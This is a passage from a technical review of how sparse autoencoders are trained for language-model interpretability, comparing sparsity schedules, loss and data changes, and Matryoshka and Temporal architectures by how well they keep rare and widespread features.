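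*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar schedule for a public collection of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. It lowered $k$ from 4,096, the number of entries in the model's vectors, to 50 over the first 10% of training. In a dictionary with 32,768 latents, the average latent is active on 12.5% of tokens at the start and 0.15% after the change, so nearly every latent has many examples to learn from early in training.

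For one SAE at layer 15, they compared the schedule with a fixed $k$ of 50. With the schedule, almost every latent fired at least once per million tokens throughout training. Without it, latents did not start to activate until about a third of the way through. Both versions ended with the same reconstruction error, but the one with the schedule reached it sooner.

Equal error doesn't show that the two dictionaries contain the same features, since rare features can hold so little energy that gaining or losing many of them hardly changes the error. He and colleagues plot how often latents fire in three of their SAEs, but not in an SAE trained without the schedule. They also count a latent as inactive if it doesn't fire in 100,000 tokens. A working latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would be counted as inactive about 37% of the time, so the count includes both rare features and training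 failures, as they acknowledge.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide the best evidence that the direction of the schedule matters. On artificial data with a true L0 of 11, they started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained them for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones at the end. Blended latents reduce reconstruction error when L0 is low, and training apparently can't undo them once L0 rises.

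Starting with a high L0 doesn't help if the final value is too low, since an SAE can drift away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. If the right L0 for Llama 3.1 8B is anywhere near 200, He and colleagues trained their SAEs for 90% of the time under a limit that encourages feature blending.

### From an L1 penalty towards a count

The p-annealing method, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced with their board-game tests, changes the form of the penalty during training. At step $s$ the penalty is

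$$\lambda_s \sum_i z_i^{\,p_s}$$

With $p = 1$, this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches zero, the penalty approaches a count of active latents, because each one adds nearly the same amount however strongly it fires. Karvonen and colleagues keep $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lower it steadily to 0.2. Starting with a low $p$ can leave the SAE stuck in a poor solution, as they saw in early experiments. Each time they lower $p$, they also use recent activations to rescale $\lambda_s$ so that the total penalty stays about the same.

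A pure count penalty doesn't shrink activations. A latent for a feature of size $a$ then lowers the loss by $a^2-\lambda$ on each token, compared with $(a-\lambda/2)^2$ under an L1 penalty. The table adds this second saving to the earlier example of features with equal energy over a passage. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 for L1 and 0.25 for the count gives both a size threshold of 0.5:

| Tokens covered | Size on each token | Saving under L1 | Saving under a count |
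|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.25 | 15.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The feature that covers 16 tokens lowers the loss by a third as much as the single-token feature under an L1 penalty, and by three-quarters as much under a count penalty. At a matched threshold, p-annealing should therefore help features that are widespread but moderately faint. However, rescaling $\lambda$ to preserve the total penalty doesn't preserve the threshold. If active latents average 2 and $\lambda$ starts at 1, a count penalty with the same total adds 2 to the loss per active latent, which raises the threshold to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, and excludes the 16-token feature. p-annealing could therefore help or hurt widespread features, depending on the coefficient.

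In the experiments, SAEs trained with p-annealing had consistently better coverage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty. They did about as well as Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and need 50% more computation per forward pass. Both methods also reduced shrinkage.

The improvement in coverage shows that p-annealing changed what individual latents represent, since coverage is higher when a dictionary has one latent per board property. The k-annealing studies don't show this. But Karvonen and colleagues did not separate common properties from rare ones, or properties that last for many moves from brief ones, so we can't tell which kind was covered better.

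### Adaptive Temporal Masking

Li and Ren (2025), in *Time-Aware Feature Selection*, propose a schedule that treats latents differently according to their recent record. "Temporal" in its name refers to training time, not to position in a text. Adaptive Temporal Masking works as follows:

1. For each latent, keep a running average of its activation and another of how strongly the reconstruction loss responds to it. Multiply the two to get an importance score $I$.
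2. Set a threshold $\theta$ at the mean score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Raise the multiple periodically to prune more latents.
3. Switch off each latent below the threshold with probability $1-e^{-r(\theta-I)/\theta}$, where $r = 0.5$, but always keep a minimum number of the most important ones.

Masking begins only after a warm-up in which all latents can activate freely.

The score probably favours frequent latents because it averages a latent's activation over the whole batch, including tokens where the activation is zero. A latent that fires with size 5 on 0.1% of tokens averages 0.005, while one that fires with size 1 on 20% averages 0.2. The rare latent will score far lower unless the loss responds much more strongly to it. The formula switches off a latent with a score near zero about 39% of the time, so a rare latent would lose up to 39% of its few examples.

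Li and Ren did not test this. They measured absorption in SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, trained on only 5 million tokens:

| SAE | L0 | Absorption score | Accuracy of the best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Temporal Masking | 3,280 | 0.007 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU | 2,666 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| L1 penalty | 8,724 | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| TopK | 40 | 0.140 | 0.77 |

They conclude that masking reduces absorption, but the SAEs had very different L0, and absorption is generally worse when L0 is low. The large difference from TopK is therefore weak evidence about masking. L0 can't explain the whole ranking, since the L1 SAE had the highest L0 but more absorption than the masked one. Still, with an L0 of 3,280, the average latent fires on 20% of tokens, and more latents are active at once than the vectors have dimensions. Results from such a dense code may not apply to SAEs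 with an L0 of 50 or 200.

### Aligned training with p-annealing

Nothing in the usual loss forces a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to agree. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found that many latents have encoder weights almost perpendicular to their decoder directions, and suspect that these are artefacts of training. Their method requires

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i = 1$$

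for every latent, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its encoder weights. During training, the method adds a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_i$ to a freely learned vector, chosen so that the result always satisfies this condition. It needs no extra loss term or setting. The constraint applies throughout training, so it isn't a schedule, but it can be combined with one.

Brzozowski and Chung combined it with p-annealing in SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Nearly all latents were alive with both methods, compared with about 73% with p-annealing alone. The combination also explained more variance at most sparsity levels, though at the highest sparsity p-annealing alone was slightly better at preserving the model's predictions.

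Raising the share of live latents from 73% to nearly 100% gives the dictionary about 1,100 more working latents. If each one represented a new feature, the pattern that Templeton and colleagues found implies that a concept could be roughly a quarter less frequent and still get its own latent. But the new latents could also split common features into smaller pieces, and we can't tell which happened from the number of live latents.

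Aligned training also made TopK dictionaries from different random seeds more alike. This could mean they learned rare features better, because it is usually the rare latents that differ between seeds, but Brzozowski and Chung did not break the result down by frequency. The constraint doesn't rule out absorption either, because the parent and child latents in the absorption proof both satisfy it exactly at any degree of absorption.

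### An experiment that would test the balance

None of these studies compares widespread and local latents with and without a schedule. One could do so by training SAEs of the same width on the same layer and data, with several random seeds for each of these settings:

- TopK with $k$ fixed at 50
- TopK with $k$ falling from 4,096 to 50
- TopK with $k$ rising from 10 to 50
- TopK with $k$ fixed at 200
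- a constant L1 penalty, with $\lambda$ chosen to give an L0 of 50
- p-annealing, also with a final L0 of 50

One could test for a change in frequency by repeating Templeton and colleagues' experiment and finding the word frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having a latent. If a schedule only revives dead latents, this frequency should fall in proportion as the number of live latents rises. A smaller fall would suggest that the extra latents went to features the dictionary already covered.

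Latents' own firing rates would be misleading here because their average is always L0 divided by the width. Raising $k$ from 50 to 200 makes the average latent fire four times as often, even if the dictionary represents exactly the same features. A test of extent should therefore compare latents of similar frequency. For example, among latents that fire on about 0.1% of tokens, one could compare $E_i(50)$, the chance that a latent is active again 50 tokens later, between schedules. If $E_i(50)$ is higher under one schedule while $R_i(50)$, the persistence of the direction itself, is similar, the schedule probably changed mainly how often latents switch off.

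Artificial sequences would give a clearer answer, because their true features are known. Half the features could last for one token and half for 50, with equal overall frequencies and sizes. Each schedule's score would be the share of each group it recovers. In a second version, the long-lasting features would be smaller but more frequent, keeping the two groups' energies equal. If a schedule changed the balance between the groups only in the second version, the cause would be the features' size or frequency rather than how long they last.

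## Changing the loss or the data to keep rare features

A feature's energy is its frequency times its mean squared size, so a rare feature has little energy unless it is very strong, whatever the sparsity setting. Researchers have tried to compensate for this by raising the feature's frequency in the training text, giving more weight to badly reconstructed tokens, replacing size with influence on the network's output, and penalising latents that fire often.

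### Training on text where the feature is common

Suppose physics makes up 0.1% of a general collection of text. In a collection of pure physics text, a feature that occurs only in physics is 1,000 times as frequent, so it has 1,000 times the energy. Features of other subjects mostly stop competing with it, but features for common words and position in the sentence still compete, because they are about as frequent in physics as anywhere else.

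Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use this idea to build what they call specialised SAEs. They start with a general SAE and a small sample of text on the subject, search a large corpus for similar text, and continue training the SAE on what they find. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. They compared three ways of searching:

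- **BM25** ranks documents by the words they share with the sample, giving rarer words more weight.
- **Dense retrieval** uses a separate network to turn each text into a vector, then picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the sample's.
- **TracIn** reranks the best 1% from either search. It computes the gradient of the SAE's loss on a candidate text and on the sample, then takes their dot product. A large positive value means that a training step on the candidate would also lower the loss on the sample.

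At equal L0, SAEs trained on any of these selections preserved the model's predictions on physics papers better than an SAE with further training on all of OpenWebText. Dense retrieval beat BM25, which did poorly on physics text in a different format. Adding TracIn to dense retrieval helped only slightly. Repeated training on the original sample improved results on physics papers but worsened them on the other format, probably because the SAE was learning the layout of the papers.

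To check for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent promotes most strongly in the model's output, and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. When the dictionary was trained on text selected by dense retrieval, the lists covered considerably more of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. The dictionary evidently became more specialised in physics, but a latent that promotes a rare word doesn't necessarily detect the concept behind it.

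O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, these SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0. A linear map also predicted less of the remaining error, as one would expect if fewer features were missing. However, about 94% of the examples came from one collection of exam questions, all in the same format. Such text is much less varied than web pages, so it may be easier to reconstruct.

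Training on more relevant data doesn't always produce the desired latent. In a research update from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs on chat conversations to try to better detect harmful requests. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between classifiers that used the SAE's latents and a linear probe on the activations. Training from scratch on chat data worked about as well.

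### The Bias in Bios test

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised SAEs make it easier to correct a biased classifier. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then applied a method called SHIFT, which switches off latents that carry the unwanted information, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

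The specialised SAEs had further training on 8 million tokens, which dense retrieval had found using just five biographies. The table gives accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst:

| SAEs | After switching off latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
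| Specialised, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Before any correction, this accuracy was 24.4%. Specialised SAEs improved on general ones by 12.5 percentage points, but by only 0.5 points after retraining.

The specialised SAEs kept their advantage over the general ones after both kinds were cut to an eighth of their latents. But only the specialised SAEs were trained further afterwards, and further training on random text might have repaired some of the damage to the general ones too.

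The test is also weak evidence about rare features, because biographies reveal gender through some of the most common words in English, such as "he" and "her". *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the much simpler fix of deleting gender-related words before training. In a different model, this gave an accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on the original unbiased data.

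### Training on what a general SAE leaves unexplained

Fine-tuning can improve reconstruction without adding features. In an experiment on layer 12 of Gemma 2B, fine-tuning a general SAE on textbooks hardly changed its encoder weights. The latents kept the same top examples, so a person labelling them would have given them the same labels.

Another option is to keep the general SAE fixed and train a small SAE on its errors. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_G$ is the general SAE's copy and $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the small SAE's output, the reconstruction loss becomes

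$$\lVert (\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_G)-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert_2^2$$

and the combined copy is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_G+\hat{\mathbf{e}}$. This reduces the size of features that the general SAE already represents. Suppose it reconstructs a common feature with an energy of 0.20 to within 5% of its size. The error then contains only 0.20 × 0.05² = 0.0005 of that energy. A rare feature with an energy of 0.002 and no latent is still there in full, so it now has four times as much energy as the remainder of the common one.

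The advantage depends on how accurate the general SAE is. If its estimate of the common feature's size were off by 20%, the remaining energy would be 0.008, and the small SAE would reduce its loss most by correcting that error first.

In the textbook experiment, the SAEs trained on errors learned latents that were rarer in web text, and whose directions differed more from the general SAE's, than those from fine-tuning or from a small SAE trained directly on the textbooks. Two raters who did not know which SAE each latent came from judged these latents more specific to mathematics and biology than those of the directly trained SAEs. Fine-tuning and direct training preserved the model's predictions slightly better, but training on the errors seems the better choice for finding unknown features in a subject. The experiment covered one model and only a few subjects.

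### Giving badly reconstructed tokens more weight

Even in specialised text, some features are rarer than others. Muhamed and colleagues address this with tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average loss over a batch of $N$ tokens with

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t)=\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\mathcal{L}_j}\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the usual loss on token $j$, including the sparsity penalty, and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The weight of token $j$ in each training step is

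$$w_j=\frac{e^{\,t\mathcal{L}_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,t\mathcal{L}_k}}$$

Take a batch of ten tokens. Nine have a loss of 1, and the tenth has a loss of 3 because it contains a feature with no latent:

| Tilt | Loss for the batch | Weight of the tenth token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 1.20 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.49 | 45% |
| 5 | 2.54 | over 99.9% |

In terms of the energy formula, the tilt multiplies a missing feature's frequency by the extra weight of its tokens. This extra weight is limited because a token's weight can rise only from $1/N$ to 1. With batches of 64 tokens, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears in about one batch in 15,600, and the tilt cannot help it in the others.

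The largest loss may also come from a token with a very long vector, such as the first token of a text in GPT-2 small, rather than from a token with a rare feature. Scaling the vectors to equal length before training would reduce this risk.

Muhamed and colleagues first tried a tilt of $10^9$ on an SAE for a tiny model trained on simple stories. Compared with ordinary training, the tilt lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. But the SAE had only 64 latents and an L0 of 16, so the average latent fired on a quarter of all tokens. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about wide, sparse dictionaries.

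On physics text, with a normal-sized SAE, a higher tilt shifted the tokens that latents promote towards rarer ones. Muhamed and colleagues scaled each SAE's total to 1 before comparing, so this shows a change in proportions, which could happen without the SAE covering a larger number of rare tokens.

Tilted SAEs also learned latents that fired more broadly. This makes sense because one broad latent can prevent very large errors on many different rare inputs, even if it describes none of them exactly. Muhamed and colleagues consider these broad latents better for detecting rare concepts but worse for precise control. A tilted loss may therefore reduce the bias towards frequent features while making the latents less specific.

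The exponentials can also make training unstable or slow at a high tilt. At very high or low L0, the average loss can increase, or many latents can become inactive.

### Replacing squared error with the effect on the output

Under squared error, a large component of an activation matters even if later layers ignore it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace this with a measure of how much the SAE's copy changes the model's predictions. They put the copy into the network, run the remaining layers and compute

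$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}},\mathbf{y})+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the original set of next-token probabilities and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the set produced with the copy. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ, and is zero when they are identical. Training changes only the SAE and leaves the network's weights fixed.

For small errors, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. Omitting feature $i$ then adds about $p_i c_i s_i^2$ to the loss, where $c_i$ is the output's sensitivity to the feature's direction. This is still proportional to the feature's frequency, so the change of loss helps a rare feature only if the output is more sensitive to its direction than to those of common features. In the earlier example, position in the sentence had an energy of 1 and a specialised topic had 0.002. Omitting the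 topic would add more to the loss than omitting position only if the output were more than 500 times as sensitive to the topic's direction.

A second version adds the squared error at every later layer, which encourages the network to process the copy much as it processes the original. For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts:

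| Training | L0 | Live latents | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | about 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | about 0.145 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | about 0.125 |

The purely end-to-end SAE therefore needed fewer than half as many latents per token. Results were similar at layers 2 and 10. Widening the standard SAE or doubling its training data did not noticeably reduce its disadvantage.

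#### A direction that squared error preserves

Layer 10 provides an example of where some of the standard SAE's capacity goes. The direction in which activations vary most at that layer is almost the same as the direction of the very long vectors at the start of each text. Braun and colleagues plotted the latents of a standard SAE and of one trained with the later-layer term. One region of the plot, where latents point away from this direction, contained 593 latents from the standard SAE and only two from the other.

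The standard SAE reproduced the direction's value accurately on all tokens. The other SAE was accurate on the first token, where the correlation between original and reconstructed values was 0.996, but on later tokens the correlation was only 0.262. To test whether this inaccuracy mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the value on later tokens with values from other texts. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 largest principal components they tested.

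This is good evidence that squared error can preserve something the network barely uses. The 593 latents were not necessarily all wasted, since each points only partly away from the direction and some had a readable meaning of their own.

In other parts of the plots, end-to-end SAEs seem to split features less. At layer 6, the standard SAE had separate latents for "posted by", "killed by" and similar phrases, while the end-to-end latents responded to "by" in many contexts. A region with many latents for late positions in the text held 91 standard latents and 18 end-to-end ones. But the end-to-end SAE had far more latents for the marker between documents. Braun and colleagues did not measure how many rare concepts had latents, so these differences don't show that rare features benefited.

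#### Costs of end-to-end training

End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard SAE training because each step runs the rest of the network. At layer 6, it took over 11 hours on one GPU, compared with under 5 hours for the standard SAE.

With the purely end-to-end SAE, activations at later layers also matched the original model's poorly. The model made similar predictions, but perhaps through different computations. SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different latents. Adding the later-layer term largely solved both problems and brought errors in the last layers close to the standard SAE's. Reconstruction at the SAE's own layer was still worse than the standard SAE's, partly because the reconstructed vectors were too short. This affected the predictions less because GPT-2 rescales vectors before using them.

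### Penalising frequent latents

An L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active latents per token. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and an L0 of 10. Every latent could fire on 1% of tokens, or eight could fire on 50% each while the other 992 account for the remaining six activations per token. The penalty is the same in both cases.

To discourage the second arrangement, Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of tokens in a batch on which latent $i$ fires, the penalty has the form

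$$\lambda\sum_i \hat{p}_i\Big(1+\frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_0}\Big)$$

The constant $p_0$ is the firing frequency at which the extra term equals the ordinary one. With $p_0=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 11 when all 1,000 latents fire equally often and about 30 when eight of them fire far more often than the rest.

This leaves a feature's energy unchanged but raises the size it needs to be worth a latent. A latent that fires exactly when its feature is present lowers the total loss only if

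$$s_i^2>\lambda\Big(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\Big)$$

With $\lambda=0.25$ and $p_0=0.1$, the minimum size is 0.50 for a feature on 0.1% of tokens and 1.22 for one on half of them.

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens, but reconstruction was slightly worse at equal L0. They also scored how well a language model's explanations of the latents predicted the latents' activations. The scores were generally better than for standard JumpReLU SAEs when weighted by how often each latent fires, but there was no clear pattern without the weighting.

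The rest of the frequency histogram hardly changed, which suggests that the penalty does little for rare features. In a JumpReLU SAE of this width, very frequent latents can make up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than 80 latents. Removing them leaves some room for other latents to be active on each token, but frees almost none of the dictionary's width.

#### Are the frequent latents worth removing?

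Splitting a latent into several can also reduce the penalty. With the values above, a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 3.0 to the penalty. Dividing those tokens among ten latents cuts this to 0.75, even if the ten together represent the same thing. Smith and colleagues warn that their method may split one unreadable latent into several that are just as unreadable.

It is also unclear whether frequent latents should be removed. Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that dense latents reflect signals in the activations. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs with different random seeds learn different dense latents, but that these span much the same subspace. The network therefore seems to contain a stable dense signal, even if the individual latents divide it up somewhat arbitrarily. Some individual latents do have a plausible meaning. *A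 Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes one in Gemma-2-2B that responds, with a lot of noise, to prepositions and conjunctions such as "because".

According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's newer public dictionaries were all trained with a frequency penalty that prevented dense (high-frequency) latents from forming. Their lack of dense latents is therefore no evidence that the network lacks dense features.

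### Choosing a remedy and noticing over-correction

When the subject is known, changing the data is the best-supported choice because it directly raises the frequency of the relevant features. End-to-end training has stronger evidence in general, but that evidence is for a different purpose, finding what affects the model's output. A tilted loss has weaker support and makes most sense when missing a rare event is worse than having vague latents. A frequency penalty mainly helps when a few unreadable latents are active on nearly every token.

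Each remedy can also go too far:

| Remedy | Sign of over-correction |
|---|---|
| Specialised text | worse results on the same subject in another format; new latents for headings or answer choices |
| Training on a general SAE's errors | new latents that fire together with common old ones and only adjust their size |
| Tilted loss | higher average error; latents that fire on unrelated rare inputs |
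| End-to-end loss | similar predictions but large errors at later layers; different latents with each seed |
| Frequency penalty | several latents with similar directions that divide one dense latent's tokens among them |

To check whether the penalty has split a feature across several latents, one can group latents with similar directions and measure the share of tokens on which any latent in the group fires. If that share matches the old latent's frequency, the penalty has probably split the feature. If no such group exists, a linear probe for the feature (position in the sentence, for example) can test whether the SAE's reconstruction still contains the information. A probe that works on the original activations but fails on the reconstruction would mean that the penalty has removed a real feature.

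## Architectures that separate widespread from local features

The remedies in the last section still compute the loss separately for each token or patch and treat all latents alike, so they don't reward an SAE for keeping a latent active across a passage or a region of an image. Several newer designs instead reserve part of the dictionary for general or widespread features, or link the codes of neighbouring tokens.

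Most of these designs try to recover features of long extent. They are evidently based on the view that standard SAEs are too local, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. The main exception is Matryoshka SAEs, which target general features rather than features of long extent.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest dictionary contains only the first latents, and each larger one includes all the smaller ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

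$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The full loss also includes the usual auxiliary term for dead latents.

A latent in the smallest dictionary affects all five reconstruction errors, while one found only in the full dictionary affects only the last. If features were perpendicular and the encoder ideal, this would only sort the features by energy. The full dictionary would contain the same features as it would without nested losses, so nested losses don't help rare features get a latent.

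Nested dictionaries make a difference when features form a hierarchy. Suppose "starts with S" has a latent in the smallest dictionary and "short" has one only in the largest. If absorption stops the letter latent from firing on "short", the smallest dictionary represents neither the letter nor the word, which raises the loss. This relies on the general feature having enough energy to get an early latent, which is plausible for "punctuation" compared with "comma", but less so for a broad topic that is weak on every token.

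In the main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs had 65,536 latents and saw 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Matryoshka SAEs also did better at changing one concept without disturbing others. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of their scores improved or held steady, while those of other SAEs often fell. Their main drawbacks were slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time.

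The nested losses can preserve a general latent alongside a more specific one, as an example from a small model trained on children's stories shows. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for "Lily", but still had one for female names in general.

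These results concern how general a feature is, not how much text it spans. "Starts with S" is a broad category, but each instance covers a single word. Nested training also protects against absorption only between latents added at different dictionary sizes. Two latents among the first 2,048 are always in the same dictionaries, so one can still absorb part of the other. Drawing the dictionary sizes at random for each batch would separate most pairs some of the time, but Bussmann and colleagues got slightly better scores with fixed sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

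### Weighting the nested losses

The small inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore give each nested loss its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \beta_m\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\Big)$$

$S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents and is zero for TopK and BatchTopK. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost weight to 0 gives a standard SAE.

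A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. It assumes a parent and a child feature that are perpendicular and of size 1, and an L1 penalty that applies only once, to the full code. The parent's latent is in the inner dictionary, which has weight $\beta$, and the child's latent is only in the full dictionary, which has weight 1.

Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, meaning the drop in the parent latent's activation when the child is present. On those tokens, absorption lowers the penalty by $\lambda\delta$ and raises the inner loss by $\beta\delta^2$. The total is lowest at

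$$\delta = \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}$$

or at 1 if this exceeds 1.

For hedging, let $w$ be the amount of the child's direction in the parent latent's decoder direction, and $q$ the share of the parent's occurrences that include the child. The inner dictionary does best with $w = q$, as before. The full dictionary does best with $w = 0$, because it has a separate latent for the child. Leaving sparsity aside, the combined error is lowest at

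$$w = \frac{\beta q}{1+\beta-q}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$, these formulas give:

| Weight of the inner loss | Absorption, $\delta$ | Hedging, $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. If the effects are additive, they cancel at a weight of about 0.43 in this example. A child present in only 3% of the parent's occurrences would need a weight of about 2.4, so no single weight works for both children.

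Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with one parent feature and three child features, each present in 15% of the parent's occurrences. An inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents, while much higher weights caused hedging and a weight of zero caused absorption. They also showed that a single weight can't always balance hedging and absorption, and suggested learning a separate weight for each latent, which they had not tried.

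For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents and made each weight a fixed multiple of the next larger dictionary's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32, kept absorption low and beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including classification with a few latents. The advantage is fairly reliable because they trained ten SAEs for each setting. However, they could not explain why higher multiples did better on one test of removing unwanted correlations.

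### Temporal SAEs

In their Temporal SAE, Bhalla and colleagues reserve a block of latents for high-level features and train it to give similar codes on adjacent tokens. They assume that high-level properties, such as the topic, stay roughly constant through a text, and that these properties alone can reconstruct most of each activation.

The high-level block has to reconstruct the activation alone, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and the full dictionary then fills in what is missing. A third term links adjacent tokens:

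$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{high}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

Let $\mathbf{g}_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level part of the code for token $t$ in the $i$th of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens. With $s$ as the cosine similarity between two codes, the third term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(\mathbf{g}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{g}_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(\mathbf{g}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{g}_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

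plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens reversed. It is low when a token's code resembles that of its own neighbour more than those of tokens from other pairs.

The comparison with other pairs prevents a trivial solution in which the block gives almost the same code to every token. Simply penalising differences between neighbours would favour that solution. In a batch of three pairs, the expression equals 0.64 if each code has a similarity of 0.9 with its neighbour and 0.1 with the other two. It rises to 1.10 if all the similarities are 0.9.

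#### Syntax and meaning in standard SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues used exam questions to test what the codes represent. They encoded the last 20 tokens of each question and labelled every token with the question's subject (meaning), the question it came from (context) and its part of speech (syntax).

On a two-dimensional map, a Matryoshka SAE's codes clustered clearly by part of speech and hardly at all by subject or question. The Temporal SAE's high-level codes clustered by subject and question, and its low-level codes by part of speech. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, but classifiers trained on the codes gave consistent results. They predicted subject and question considerably better from Temporal SAE codes than from BatchTopK or Matryoshka codes, and part of speech about as well.

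All the SAEs had the same width, L0 and input activations, so the standard ones could have represented the subject better than they did. This is good evidence that their training objective contributes to the local bias. But the test favours Temporal SAEs somewhat, because the subject and the question are the kind of information that adjacent tokens share.

The gain cost little in reconstruction:

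| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Variance explained | Roughness, all latents | High-level block | Low-level block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 75% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 75% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK | 76% | 0.13 | – | – |

Roughness here is the largest change in a latent's activation between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation vector, averaged over the latents active in a text. The Temporal SAE had the same average roughness as the BatchTopK SAE, so its new loss seems to have sorted steady latents into one block more than it made the dictionary steadier overall. In the Matryoshka SAE, the inner latents were rougher than the outer ones, which is further evidence that making latents general doesn't make them widespread.

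#### Choosing what to compare

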